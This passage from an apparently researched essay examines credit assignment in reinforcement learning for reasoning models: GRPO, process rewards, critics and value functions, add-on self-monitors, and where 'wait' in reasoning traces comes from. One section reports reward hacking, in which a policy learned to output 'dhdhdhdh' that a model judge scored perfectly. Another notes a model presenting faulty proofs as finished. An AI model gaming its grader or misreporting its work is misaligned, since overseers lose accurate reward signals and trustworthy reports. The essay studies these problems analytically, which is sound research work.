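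The last row of the table shows why learning may take many attempts. Chance also makes steps that have no effect on the answer more or less likely. Suppose a harmless phrase appears at random in four of the eight attempts. In three groups out of seven, those four will include both of the correct attempts or neither, and the phrase will get a weight of +2.31 or −2.31, twice the size of the weight on the wrong turn. These accidents cancel out over time. After 100 groups, the phrase's average weight will typically be about 0.15 in either direction, while a wrong turn that follows the pattern in the table will still average −1.15. But 100 groups of eight attempts at 23,000 tokens each come to more than 18 million tokens. The model also learns many other things from that text, but a person who reviewed her solution might have needed only one attempt to learn this one.

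GRPO's division by length makes this problem worse. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that failed attempts are on average 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. If the correct attempt in the example has 10,000 tokens and the five wrong ones have 20,000 each, every token in a wrong attempt counts half as much as a token in the correct one. The wrong turn's total is then 1.73 − 1.44 = +0.29, so training encourages it. Developers can avoid this by giving every token the same weight, so the flaw is in GRPO's formula rather than in outcome rewards generally.

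The reply also assumes that the network treats the mistake as the same one when it recurs in different words or in another problem. Otherwise, each occurrence counts as a separate event and there is little to average.

Zhang describes giving every token equal credit as crude but workable for shorter attempts. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take from 10 to more than 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. If it makes a fatal mistake on turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions are penalized too. Karpathy's objection is therefore strong with regard to noise and inefficiency, especially for longer tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to avoid missteps from final answers alone.

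### Averaging over attempts and monitoring within one

The model can't use the advantage to monitor whether an attempt is going badly while it is still under way, because the training program calculates the advantage only after all eight attempts are over and never gives it to the model as an input. This is true even if averaging eventually discourages every bad step.

Averaging over many attempts might still train a model to respond to its own slips. Suppose a model makes a slip in 20 per cent of its attempts. It succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts without a slip. After a slip, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time if it carries on and 50 per cent of the time if it rechecks its work. A model that never rechecks succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of attempts. One that rechecks after slips succeeds in 82 per cent, so the reward favours rechecking. If the network's internal activity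 differs in some way after a slip, training can strengthen the connection between that difference and the decision to recheck. The result would look a lot like monitoring used for control.

But a model that rechecks every time also scores 82 per cent. The reward distinguishes the two models only if unnecessary checks lower the success rate. If rechecking sound work sometimes spoils it, lowering its success rate from 90 to 85 per cent, the model that always rechecks falls to 78 per cent, and the reward then favours selective checking. A limit on the length of attempts could have a similar effect.

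Outcome rewards can favour a monitor under the right conditions, but they don't require one. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so a model has no incentive to abstain.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

The obvious remedy is to grade the steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the scores for each step, where each score depends on the problem and the work so far. It cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, as showing that such scores can improve mathematical reasoning.

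One version of GRPO rewards individual steps. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. In DeepSeek's version, the sum also includes the token's own step. If a wrong turn scores −1 and the two sound steps after it score +0.8 each, the tokens of the wrong turn get −1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = +0.6, while those of the first sound step get +1.6. Training can therefore encourage a wrong turn, though less than the sound step after it, even when the grader scores every step correctly.

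A perfect grader is also hard to get. An automatic checker has nothing to compare half a solution with. When Patel asked why process rewards hadn't become standard, Karpathy replied that nobody had an obvious way to assign partial credit automatically. People can label steps by hand, but this is expensive.

Another approach is to have the model continue many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and to credit the step with the change in success rate. With 16 continuations from each step, an attempt with 100 steps requires 1,600 continuations, and the estimates are still rough. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so this method could easily miss a step that lowers the rate to 20 per cent. An accurate value function would make most of these continuations unnecessary.

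Zhang proves that when an agent acts in the world, a log of its text, actions and results may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent presses a button whenever a hidden lock is open and waits whenever it is shut, and every run succeeds. The log fits a world in which pressing always works and waiting sometimes fails, but it fits equally well a world in which waiting always works and pressing sometimes fails. To find out which is true, researchers would have to restore the same situation and try both actions, which is easy in a chess program but often impossible on a live website.

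*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes a way to learn step scores from final answers alone. It assumes that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. If the answer is wrong, at least one step should score badly, and the method learns which. This assumption suits a finished proof better than a reasoning trace, where a model can take a wrong turn, notice it and recover. A grader that assumes successful attempts contain no bad steps will learn to overlook these wrong turns, which a self-monitoring model should catch.

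### How policies learn to fool a judge

Many developers would like to use another language model as the grader. According to Karpathy, laboratories show this model a partial solution and the correct answer, then ask it how well the agent is doing. But the agent learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs scored highly by mistake.

Karpathy gave an example in which a language model judged entire solutions. Training worked well for a while, but then the reward jumped until the policy appeared to have solved every problem perfectly. When the researchers read its solutions, they found that they began reasonably and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had contained no such text, and the judge happened to give it full marks. Once a few attempts contained something like it, the policy gradient made it more likely, because the policy gradient reinforces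 whatever earns a high reward, whether or not it is a good idea.

The developers can add this string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge will have other blind spots. Karpathy estimated that training against a model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He conceded that repeated repairs would probably make the blind spots harder to find. His figures are rough impressions and the story is an anecdote, but the mechanism follows from the update rule, which does not distinguish between a solution that deserves its score and one that exploits an error.

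Textbooks disagree about whether process rewards or outcome rewards are easier to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes process rewards as easier to exploit when they are badly specified, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates them as harder to exploit than outcome rewards. Much of the disagreement comes from what each book means by an outcome reward. In the *Guide*, it comes from a neural network trained to grade final answers, which a policy can fool like any other learned judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it comes from a verifier. A program that checks whether the answer is 204 has few weaknesses to exploit, though it will also accept a 204 reached through two errors that cancelled out.

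The *Guide* also describes a way to limit the damage, which is to reward the *change* in a running estimate of partial credit instead of adding up step scores. If the estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and the developers set it back to 0 at the end, the extra rewards are +0.5, −0.3, +0.6 and −0.8, which add up to zero. The policy therefore can't raise its total by getting high scores from the judge along the way, and the policy that is best at reaching correct answers remains the best overall. The *Guide* treats this as a guarantee for process rewards in general, but it holds only when developers reward differences between scores in this way. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that training will find the best policy.

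### Letting the model find its own mistake

Yang and colleagues had a model correct itself instead of using step scores. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, one of its own failed attempts and a human-written solution, and told it to check each step of the attempt, find the first mistake and write one replacement step. The model then continued from that step. The main test used 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts.

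| Where the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the mistake | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the mistake | 0.071% | 29 |
| Its own correction, written with the human solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| Its own correction, written without the human solution | 0.171% | 47 |

Retrying from just before the mistake made almost no difference, so the model needed a better step as well as knowledge of where it had gone wrong. Its corrections raised the success rate about 22-fold when it could see the human solution, but only 2.4-fold when it could not. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the attempt with a correct solution, which is easier than noticing an error unaided. The 2.4-fold gain still suggests that the model could find and repair some of its own errors.

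The researchers then trained the model to write its corrections in place of the original mistakes, and followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, rose by nearly 14 per cent over the original model. The average gain across four benchmarks was nearly 10 per cent. These gains reflect both stages, so they overstate what the corrections alone contributed.

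Three months after Karpathy described the kind of review he found missing, this method came close to providing it, though it needs an answer key that a person solving a new problem wouldn't have. Many other groups have worked on the same problem. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit within an attempt in papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Zhang read 42 of these papers closely and found that 32 explicitly responded to the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps.

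### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Reinforcement learning was already producing impressive results when Karpathy criticised it. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributed this to advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in using more computation for each problem.

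The results since then are much stronger. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results from an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that it produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families, nearly every one from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent, and 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One 62-page manuscript settles whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions.

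The same model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a month earlier. That effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). With so many agents, a system can make up for poor judgement within each attempt by making many attempts. This explains the October manuscripts much less well, because a single agent that worked for hours without human guidance must have avoided most wrong turns or recovered from them. Models trained with reinforcement learning can sustain long and original arguments, contrary to one reading of Karpathy's criticism.

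However, Karpathy claimed that models learn wastefully, and the manuscripts show only what a model can do after it has learned. A model could become excellent at mathematics even if its training was wasteful. OpenAI reported how much computation an average result took, but not how much the training took.

The announcement also didn't explain how OpenAI trained the model. Outcome rewards may have been enough at a large enough scale, in which case the manuscripts would be strong evidence that learning doesn't need a separate review. Or OpenAI may have found a workable form of partial credit, or trained the model on reviews of its own attempts, as Karpathy had hoped someone would. Either of these would support Karpathy. He told Patel that the laboratories were too closed for outsiders to know what they were doing. DeepSeek has been more open. Willison (2025) notes that DeepSeekMath-V2, which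 reached the same Olympiad standard as OpenAI's 2025 model, came with downloadable weights and a paper.

With proofs, the two kinds of reward partly overlap. A computer checks every line of a Lean proof before accepting it, so a single reward for the finished proof carries far more information about its reasoning than a reward for a matching numerical answer would. The reward still doesn't grade the false starts in the reasoning trace that came before the proof. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems the previous February, including one that the company at first believed was correct and later judged to be wrong.

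The errors in the October collection provide some evidence about the model's ability to check itself. Leech and colleagues report that by October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, so the model had presented some faulty work as finished. That is a small number for 722 manuscripts, and human mathematicians often have to repair their proofs too. The model's responses to the roughly 3,600 problems it did not solve would be more informative than a count of its successes. They would show whether it usually reported that it had failed, and so could tell its good proofs from its bad ones, or usually submitted confident but faulty proofs that the graders and proof checkers had to catch.

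## Value functions and other parts of an agent that judge its progress

GRPO does not estimate how well an attempt is going before a checker grades it. Reinforcement learning has an older tool for this, the value function, which a critic learns during training to estimate future reward. An accurate critic could distinguish a mistake from the recovery that followed it, so it is the most obvious candidate for a monitor in an agent that learns from reward.

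### The temporal-difference error

Suppose a critic puts a model's chance of solving a problem at 0.6. The model then tries an unhelpful substitution, and the estimate drops to 0.2. The temporal-difference error measures this change:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the step, *V* is the critic's estimate, and *r* is any reward that arrives with the step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but developers usually set it to 1 for reasoning models. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. This negative error already counts against the substitution, though the model may still have thousands of tokens to write before a checker grades its answer.

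The error can correct both the critic and the policy. If the critic moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one, 0.6 becomes 0.56, by the same arithmetic as the payoff learner's running average. The policy, called the actor in this arrangement, becomes less likely to try that substitution in similar situations.

The table follows a whole attempt in which the model recovers and gets the right answer, for a reward of 1.

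| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Temporal-difference error | Final reward minus estimate before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a sound start | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Takes a wrong turn | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Carries on with it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Drops it and finds a method that works | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Finishes correctly | 0.7 | Attempt over | +0.3 | +0.3 |

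GRPO would give all five steps the same positive advantage. The temporal-difference errors are negative at the wrong turn and positive at the recovery. They add up to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the critic's initial estimate of 0.5.

In practice, developers mix the last two columns. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, gives each step its own error plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

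*A*ₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 0 this gives the temporal-difference errors, and with λ at 1 it gives the last column. The wrong turn gets −0.24 when λ is 0.5, but +0.22 when λ is 0.9. A low λ looks better here only because the critic is right. If a critic scored an unusual but good idea as a wrong turn, a low λ would discourage the idea even in attempts where it led to the answer. A high λ relies more on the final result, which is noisy but isn't affected by the critic's errors.

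### Whether a critic counts as a monitor

In chess, a value function estimates how good a position is for the program. A sudden fall in the estimate may mean that the program blundered or that its opponent found a strong reply. A language model that reasons without tools has no opponent. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's state as the problem plus every token the model has written so far. Because the problem stays the same, a fall in the estimate from 0.6 to 0.2 can only be a response to what the model wrote.

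*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a critic judging a model's progress. The critic's estimate rose when the model had narrowed a problem down to some candidate values, and again when the model worked out that the term it needed was 4/5.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of prediction errors also supports calling the critic a monitor. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that, on this account, the error signal in an actor-critic system indicates that the system's own estimate of reward was inaccurate. An error of −0.4 would then be partly about the earlier estimate of 0.6. But the error is the same whether the model took a bad step or the estimate had been too high all along.

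The case against is that a critic reads the model's reasoning as an outsider would. Even if it starts as a copy of the policy, it is a separate network that receives the written text but not the policy's internal activity. Some critics also have information that the policy lacks. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the critic for mathematics problems received the correct answer and a worked solution, which made it more like a teacher marking with an answer key than a student checking her own work.

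The policy also never receives the critic's estimates during an attempt. The training program uses them afterward to adjust the policy, and developers normally leave the critic out of the finished model. The critic is therefore "spylike" in Nelson and Narens's sense, because it monitors an attempt but can affect only later ones, through training.

Shen and colleagues' critic also helps to decide which problems the model practises. Before the model attempts a problem, the training program combines the critic's estimate with the model's past results on that problem to get a probability of success, *p*. It then accepts the problem with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), although every problem has a small minimum chance of being accepted. It always accepts a problem with *p* at 0.5 but usually skips one with *p* at 0.95, since 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 is only 0.19. The student preparing for an exam similarly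 gave more time to items she had not yet learned. Here, however, the training program makes the choice, and the finished model has no such mechanism.

A value function can control a decision while it is being made, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and spends more of its search on the promising ones. If a line of play lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.2, the program can choose another before it moves. But these estimates are about the game, not the program's own thinking. A reasoning model's critic does evaluate reasoning, but can't redirect it. To combine monitoring, in Nelson and Narens's sense, with control, an agent would need an estimate about its own thinking and a way to use that estimate in deciding what to think next.

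### Sutskever's argument and DeepSeek's doubts

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in a November 2025 conversation with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that in the usual kind of training, a model working on a long task learns nothing until it proposes a solution. A chess player who loses a piece can tell before the game ends that something went wrong. Similarly, if a model explores an approach for a thousand steps and concludes that it is unpromising, a value function could provide a training signal for the earlier choice of that approach. Sutskever expected developers to use value functions in future, if they weren't already doing so.

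*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, gives two reasons for training them without a critic (a learned value function). First, a critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Second, it is hard to predict the final reward from part of an answer, and harder still when a model reflects and revises, because the model may later contradict what it has written.

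A value is an average over everything that might come next, including corrections, so it is still meaningful when a model revises its work. If the model nearly always corrected a certain mistake, the correct estimate would hardly fall when it made that mistake. An accurate critic must therefore estimate how likely the policy is to catch its own mistakes, as well as whether a step is sound. This makes DeepSeek's objection directly relevant to metacognition, because the better a model is at correcting itself, the more its critic has to account for that ability.

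Sutskever told Patel that the objection showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that learning such a function might be difficult, but he saw no reason to think it was impossible. He later conceded that anything a value function makes possible "you can do without, just more slowly". He thought a more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

Sutskever's concession fits some of his examples better than others. The thousand wasted steps concern training, where a value function lets an agent learn sooner what it could also learn from enough attempts. But he also said that a teenager learning to drive immediately senses how badly it is going and can correct herself without a teacher. And he described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever suspects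 that emotions shape the human value function. Both people need a value estimate while they are deciding, which a critic that works only during training doesn't provide. These examples don't contradict his concession, since a policy might still learn to make an equivalent estimate internally, but they describe a different use of value functions from the one most developers have tested.

### What critics added to the training of reasoning models

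Experiments have partly answered DeepSeek's doubt about difficulty. Seven months before the interview, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance had trained a reasoning model with a critic. They started from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method that uses one. Plain PPO scored 5 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, because the critic failed to learn and the model began answering without reasoning first. GRPO had scored 47 per cent with the same base model, and DAPO, an improved method without a critic, had scored 50. Their modified version of PPO, VAPO, scored 60.

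Much of PPO's failure has been traced to how developers had set up the critic. It started as a copy of a model that had learned to grade finished answers, so its estimates for unfinished ones were biased. PPO also used a λ of 0.95, which means a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of the final reward. Almost all the rest of that token's training signal comes from the critic's estimates. VAPO trained the critic in advance, taught it from final results, and raised λ for longer answers.

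| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without training the critic in advance | 11 |
| Without teaching the critic from the final result | 33 |
| Without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| Without extra imitation of correct attempts | 54 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The imitation step doesn't need a critic, and removing it cuts VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO by 6 points, so the comparison probably overstates the critic's contribution. DeepSeek also found that λ mattered when it tested PPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 but nearly as well at 1.0.

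The results from 2026 are better evidence because the methods they compare have more in common. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a critic so that a model could learn from one attempt per problem, without waiting for a whole group to finish. Plain VAPO collapsed in their set-up. Their version updated the critic twice for each policy update and froze part of its network, and stayed stable for about a thousand steps. Developers then used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues compared critics with an up-to-date variant of GRPO on models of up to 397 billion parameters.

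| Comparison | With a critic | GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Hou and colleagues, repairing real software | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| Shen and colleagues, 35-billion-parameter model, average of seven tests | 80.5 | 76.4 |
| Shen and colleagues, 397-billion-parameter model, average of five tests | 87.3 | 85.1 |

In the 35-billion-parameter comparison, the critic also chose practice problems, which may account for some of the gain. The critic did not choose problems for the largest model, so that model's improvement must have come from other parts of the training method.

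The critic seemed to help more when the model made only one attempt at each problem, because there was no group average to compare that attempt with. Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.9 with a critic, while the best results of two methods without critics were 70.4 and 67.4, and both declined with further training. The lower result came from NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashREINFORCE* that the method remained stable for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model and 6,000 on a smaller one. It also did slightly better than the critic on one small model in Shen and colleagues' tests. One-attempt training therefore doesn't always need a critic, though it may be harder to keep stable without one.

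Wei and colleagues tested Sutskever's concession more directly. In over 1,200 training runs, they varied how many attempts the policy learned from in each update. Training with a critic generally worked better than GRPO when there were few attempts, but GRPO usually caught up as the number grew. For agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer, training with a critic on 128 attempts per update matched GRPO on 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18 to 29 per cent less compute because it had no critic to train.

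"Just more slowly" describes this result fairly well, but GRPO did not catch up everywhere. When a simulated robot had to run for 200 steps, some versions with a critic were still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update, the most Wei and colleagues tried. GRPO tended to catch up later on longer tasks, so critics may matter more as agents take on longer work.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) offers a possible explanation of why GRPO does so well. To calculate an update, the training program works backwards through the network to find how earlier computation affected later tokens. The paper argues that this calculation already carries some of the information a critic would supply. The argument relies on a simplified version of text generation in which choices vary continuously, whereas real tokens are discrete. Even if it holds for real models, the signal exists only during training,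 so it doesn't give the policy a way to monitor its own progress.

### How well critics judge individual steps

A critic can improve training without being good at spotting mistakes. Much of its use is as a baseline, which makes failure on an easy problem count for more than failure on a hard one. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in long failed attempts, where the average advantage was close to zero for hard problems and strongly negative for easy ones from start to finish.

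Successful methods rely only partly on the critic's estimates at each step. Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5*l*) for an attempt of *l* tokens. In long attempts, the final result then gets about half the weight at the first token and a larger share at later tokens. In Wei and colleagues' simulated control tasks, setting λ to 1 changed the scores by no more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. In those tasks, at least, using the critic's step-by-step errors gave almost no benefit beyond using the critic as a baseline.

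*TPPO* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on those errors. It estimates the true value at different points in a response by having the model continue from each point many times. In some of its examples, an ordinary PPO critic predicted a rise where the chance of success had fallen, or the reverse. A critic that made this mistake might have reported +0.4 for the wrong turn in the table. *TPPO* attributes such mistakes to critics estimating each point separately, so it builds a critic that adds up changes along the response.

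In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. They think ordinary critics, which produce an estimate in a single step, are too limited to judge complex reasoning. Their critic's estimates were more accurate than those of ordinary critics, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and it led to better policies than ordinary critics or methods without a critic. These results fit Sutskever's view that difficulty alone was a poor reason to give up on value functions. They also suggest that judging a line of reasoning may require reasoning, in which case a good monitor will need a lot of computation.

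### Agents that consult a critic or a second network

A policy could also use its critic's evaluation before acting. Schaeffer (2021), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines*, proposed this to explain why people sometimes recognise a mistake as soon as they make it, without new information. Such mistakes are puzzling because people already had the information they needed to recognise them.

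Schaeffer distinguishes two ways for an agent to choose an action: evaluating the possible actions and picking the best, which is slow when there are many, or using a policy that produces an action directly. In an agent with both an actor (the policy) and a critic (the evaluator), the critic may therefore rate an action as bad even though the actor proposed it. In Schaeffer's Metacognitive Actor Critic, the actor proposes an action, gets the critic's estimate, and revises the proposal until the estimate is good enough or time runs out. A version built from deep neural networks detected some of its own poor actions immediately and without outside information.

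This arrangement lets the critic's estimate influence the agent's actions in a way it can't in ordinary training. It is also the closest of these designs to Nelson and Narens's loop, since the agent compares an estimate with a standard and decides whether to continue. But the critic can catch only mistakes it has learned to recognise. If the actor and critic learn from the same experience, the critic may well miss the mistakes the actor makes.

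Other researchers add a second network to judge the first. Vargas Mazuera (2025), in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, gave agents a second-order network. In the perceptual tasks, it compares the main network's input with the main network's reconstruction of that input, then bets on whether the main network is right. The design resembles the monkeys' betting tasks. It improved results in perceptual tasks and simple single-agent video games, but a second-order network alone gave no consistent benefit when several agents learned together.

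The gains in the video games are hard to attribute to self-monitoring. Vargas Mazuera ran each version only three times, and the successful version also had a cascade model, which lets activity in the network build up gradually. The cascade model could have helped even without self-monitoring.

### Monitors that the agent ignored

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, ran a more demanding test with 20 repetitions of each main version. The agent's environment was a ring with food and two predators, and Xie measured how much food the agent ate per death. Three modules monitored the agent's network. One produced signals for confidence, surprise and attention, another predicted the network's own activity five steps ahead, and a third estimated how much was happening, as a kind of felt time. In the first design, the agent received the modules' outputs as extra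 inputs, which it could learn to use or ignore.

The agent learned not to use the monitors' signals. After 10,000 steps, the agent with monitors ate 0.75 pieces of food per death and the agent without them ate 0.74. In the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence stayed close to 0.47, and neither confidence nor surprise reacted when a predator caught the agent. When Xie changed the confidence signal by 0.5, the agent's choices barely changed. The condition about action calls for this intervention, and the add-on monitor clearly failed it. Xie's explanation is that the signals were a delayed and less detailed copy of information the agent already had, so training gave it no reason to use them.

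Xie then connected the monitors to the agent's decisions, so the agent could no longer bypass them. Low confidence made the agent explore more, surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the agent's predictions of its own activity were a direct input to its choice of action. Xie compared the designs in a harder world where predators changed their behaviour, some food was poisonous and the agent's observations were unreliable.

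| Agent, after 50,000 steps in the harder world | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Monitors as extra inputs | 0.90 |
| Monitors wired into decisions | 1.08 |
| No monitors | 1.03 |
| No monitors, larger network | 1.18 |

The wired-in monitors did better than the add-on version, but the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). They did only slightly better than the agent with no monitors, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.67). A larger network without monitors had the highest average, though it was not significantly better than the wired-in version. Xie therefore concludes that wiring the monitors in probably undid some harm from the add-on design, and that extra capacity might explain even that improvement.

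These results count against the assumption that an agent will use a monitor just because it has one. They are weaker evidence about whether an accurate monitor would help. Xie trained the surprise signal and the self-predictions against the network's actual activity, but no part of the training compared confidence with how well the agent was doing. Training a critic does involve that comparison, but Xie's agents had no critic. The agents were also tiny, with fewer than 40,000 parameters, and their world was simple enough that watching the predators may have been enough.

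Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2022), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose making self-monitoring worthwhile by changing the environment instead of the agent. Their environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do in other circumstances. For example, an environment might reward an agent only if it would have made the same choice after a different history of rewards. Observing its surroundings is not enough for the agent, because the reward depends on how the agent itself would behave. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and that its average performance could measure how self-reflective it is. They also found that a simple modification seemed to improve some standard agents in one type of these environments. A high score would show self-knowledge,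 but not necessarily an ability to tell when its reasoning has gone wrong, because an agent could predict its own choices perfectly without knowing which were mistakes.

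## Checking and backtracking in trained reasoning models

Xie's agents received signals from a monitor and learned to ignore them. A reasoning model usually has no separate monitor, so any self-monitoring has to happen in the network that writes the reasoning trace. Traces often appear to show self-monitoring, as when a model recalculates a sum, abandons an approach, or writes "wait" and goes back a few lines. Outcome rewards don't require these behaviors, so researchers have tried to find out where they come from and whether they affect the answer.

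### What DeepSeek saw during training

The best-known case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. The reward depended only on the final answer and a simple format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and responses grew steadily longer.

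DeepSeek also counted ten words that people associate with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of these models' reasoning, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that a model is reconsidering something. But the word count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list includes "but" and "however", which appear in any argument, and longer responses contain more of every word.

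DeepSeek's most famous example comes from partway through training. The model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and reached

*x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0.

The model then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Guo and colleagues present this as a model learning to rethink, but in the part of the trace they published, it restarts by squaring both sides, just as it did the first time. The model had clearly learned to write about having second thoughts, but we can't tell from that passage whether it had found a fault or a better method.

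### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, searched for the origin of "wait" in the training histories of open models. They looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 the trained model still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Similar phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place.

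The word usually comes from training data. OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned it during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base model | 10.8% | 0 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 91.4% | Below 0.01 |
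| OLMo-3 7B after pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-3 7B after mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, final base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| OLMo-3 7B after reinforcement learning | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The Qwen base model's low score is partly due to an unfamiliar prompt format, but the model still became very good at these problems while writing "wait" only four times in more than two million tokens. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning multiplied the use of "wait", which the base model already wrote. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, "wait" did not become more frequent. In another model, which they had deliberately taught to write "wait", their training removed the word.

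R1-Zero may also be a case of amplification, since "wait" was already present, though rare, at the start. Kou and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found reflective behaviour in base models before reinforcement learning. The one exception among their 18 cases, a model trained from Qwen3-4B, shows that training can also establish the word when the base model almost never uses it. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about once in 3,400.

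### How the starting model's habits limit what it learns

Counting a word can miss checks that a model words differently or makes without comment. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for the behaviour itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

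Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30. They then had another language model label four behaviours in the traces: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

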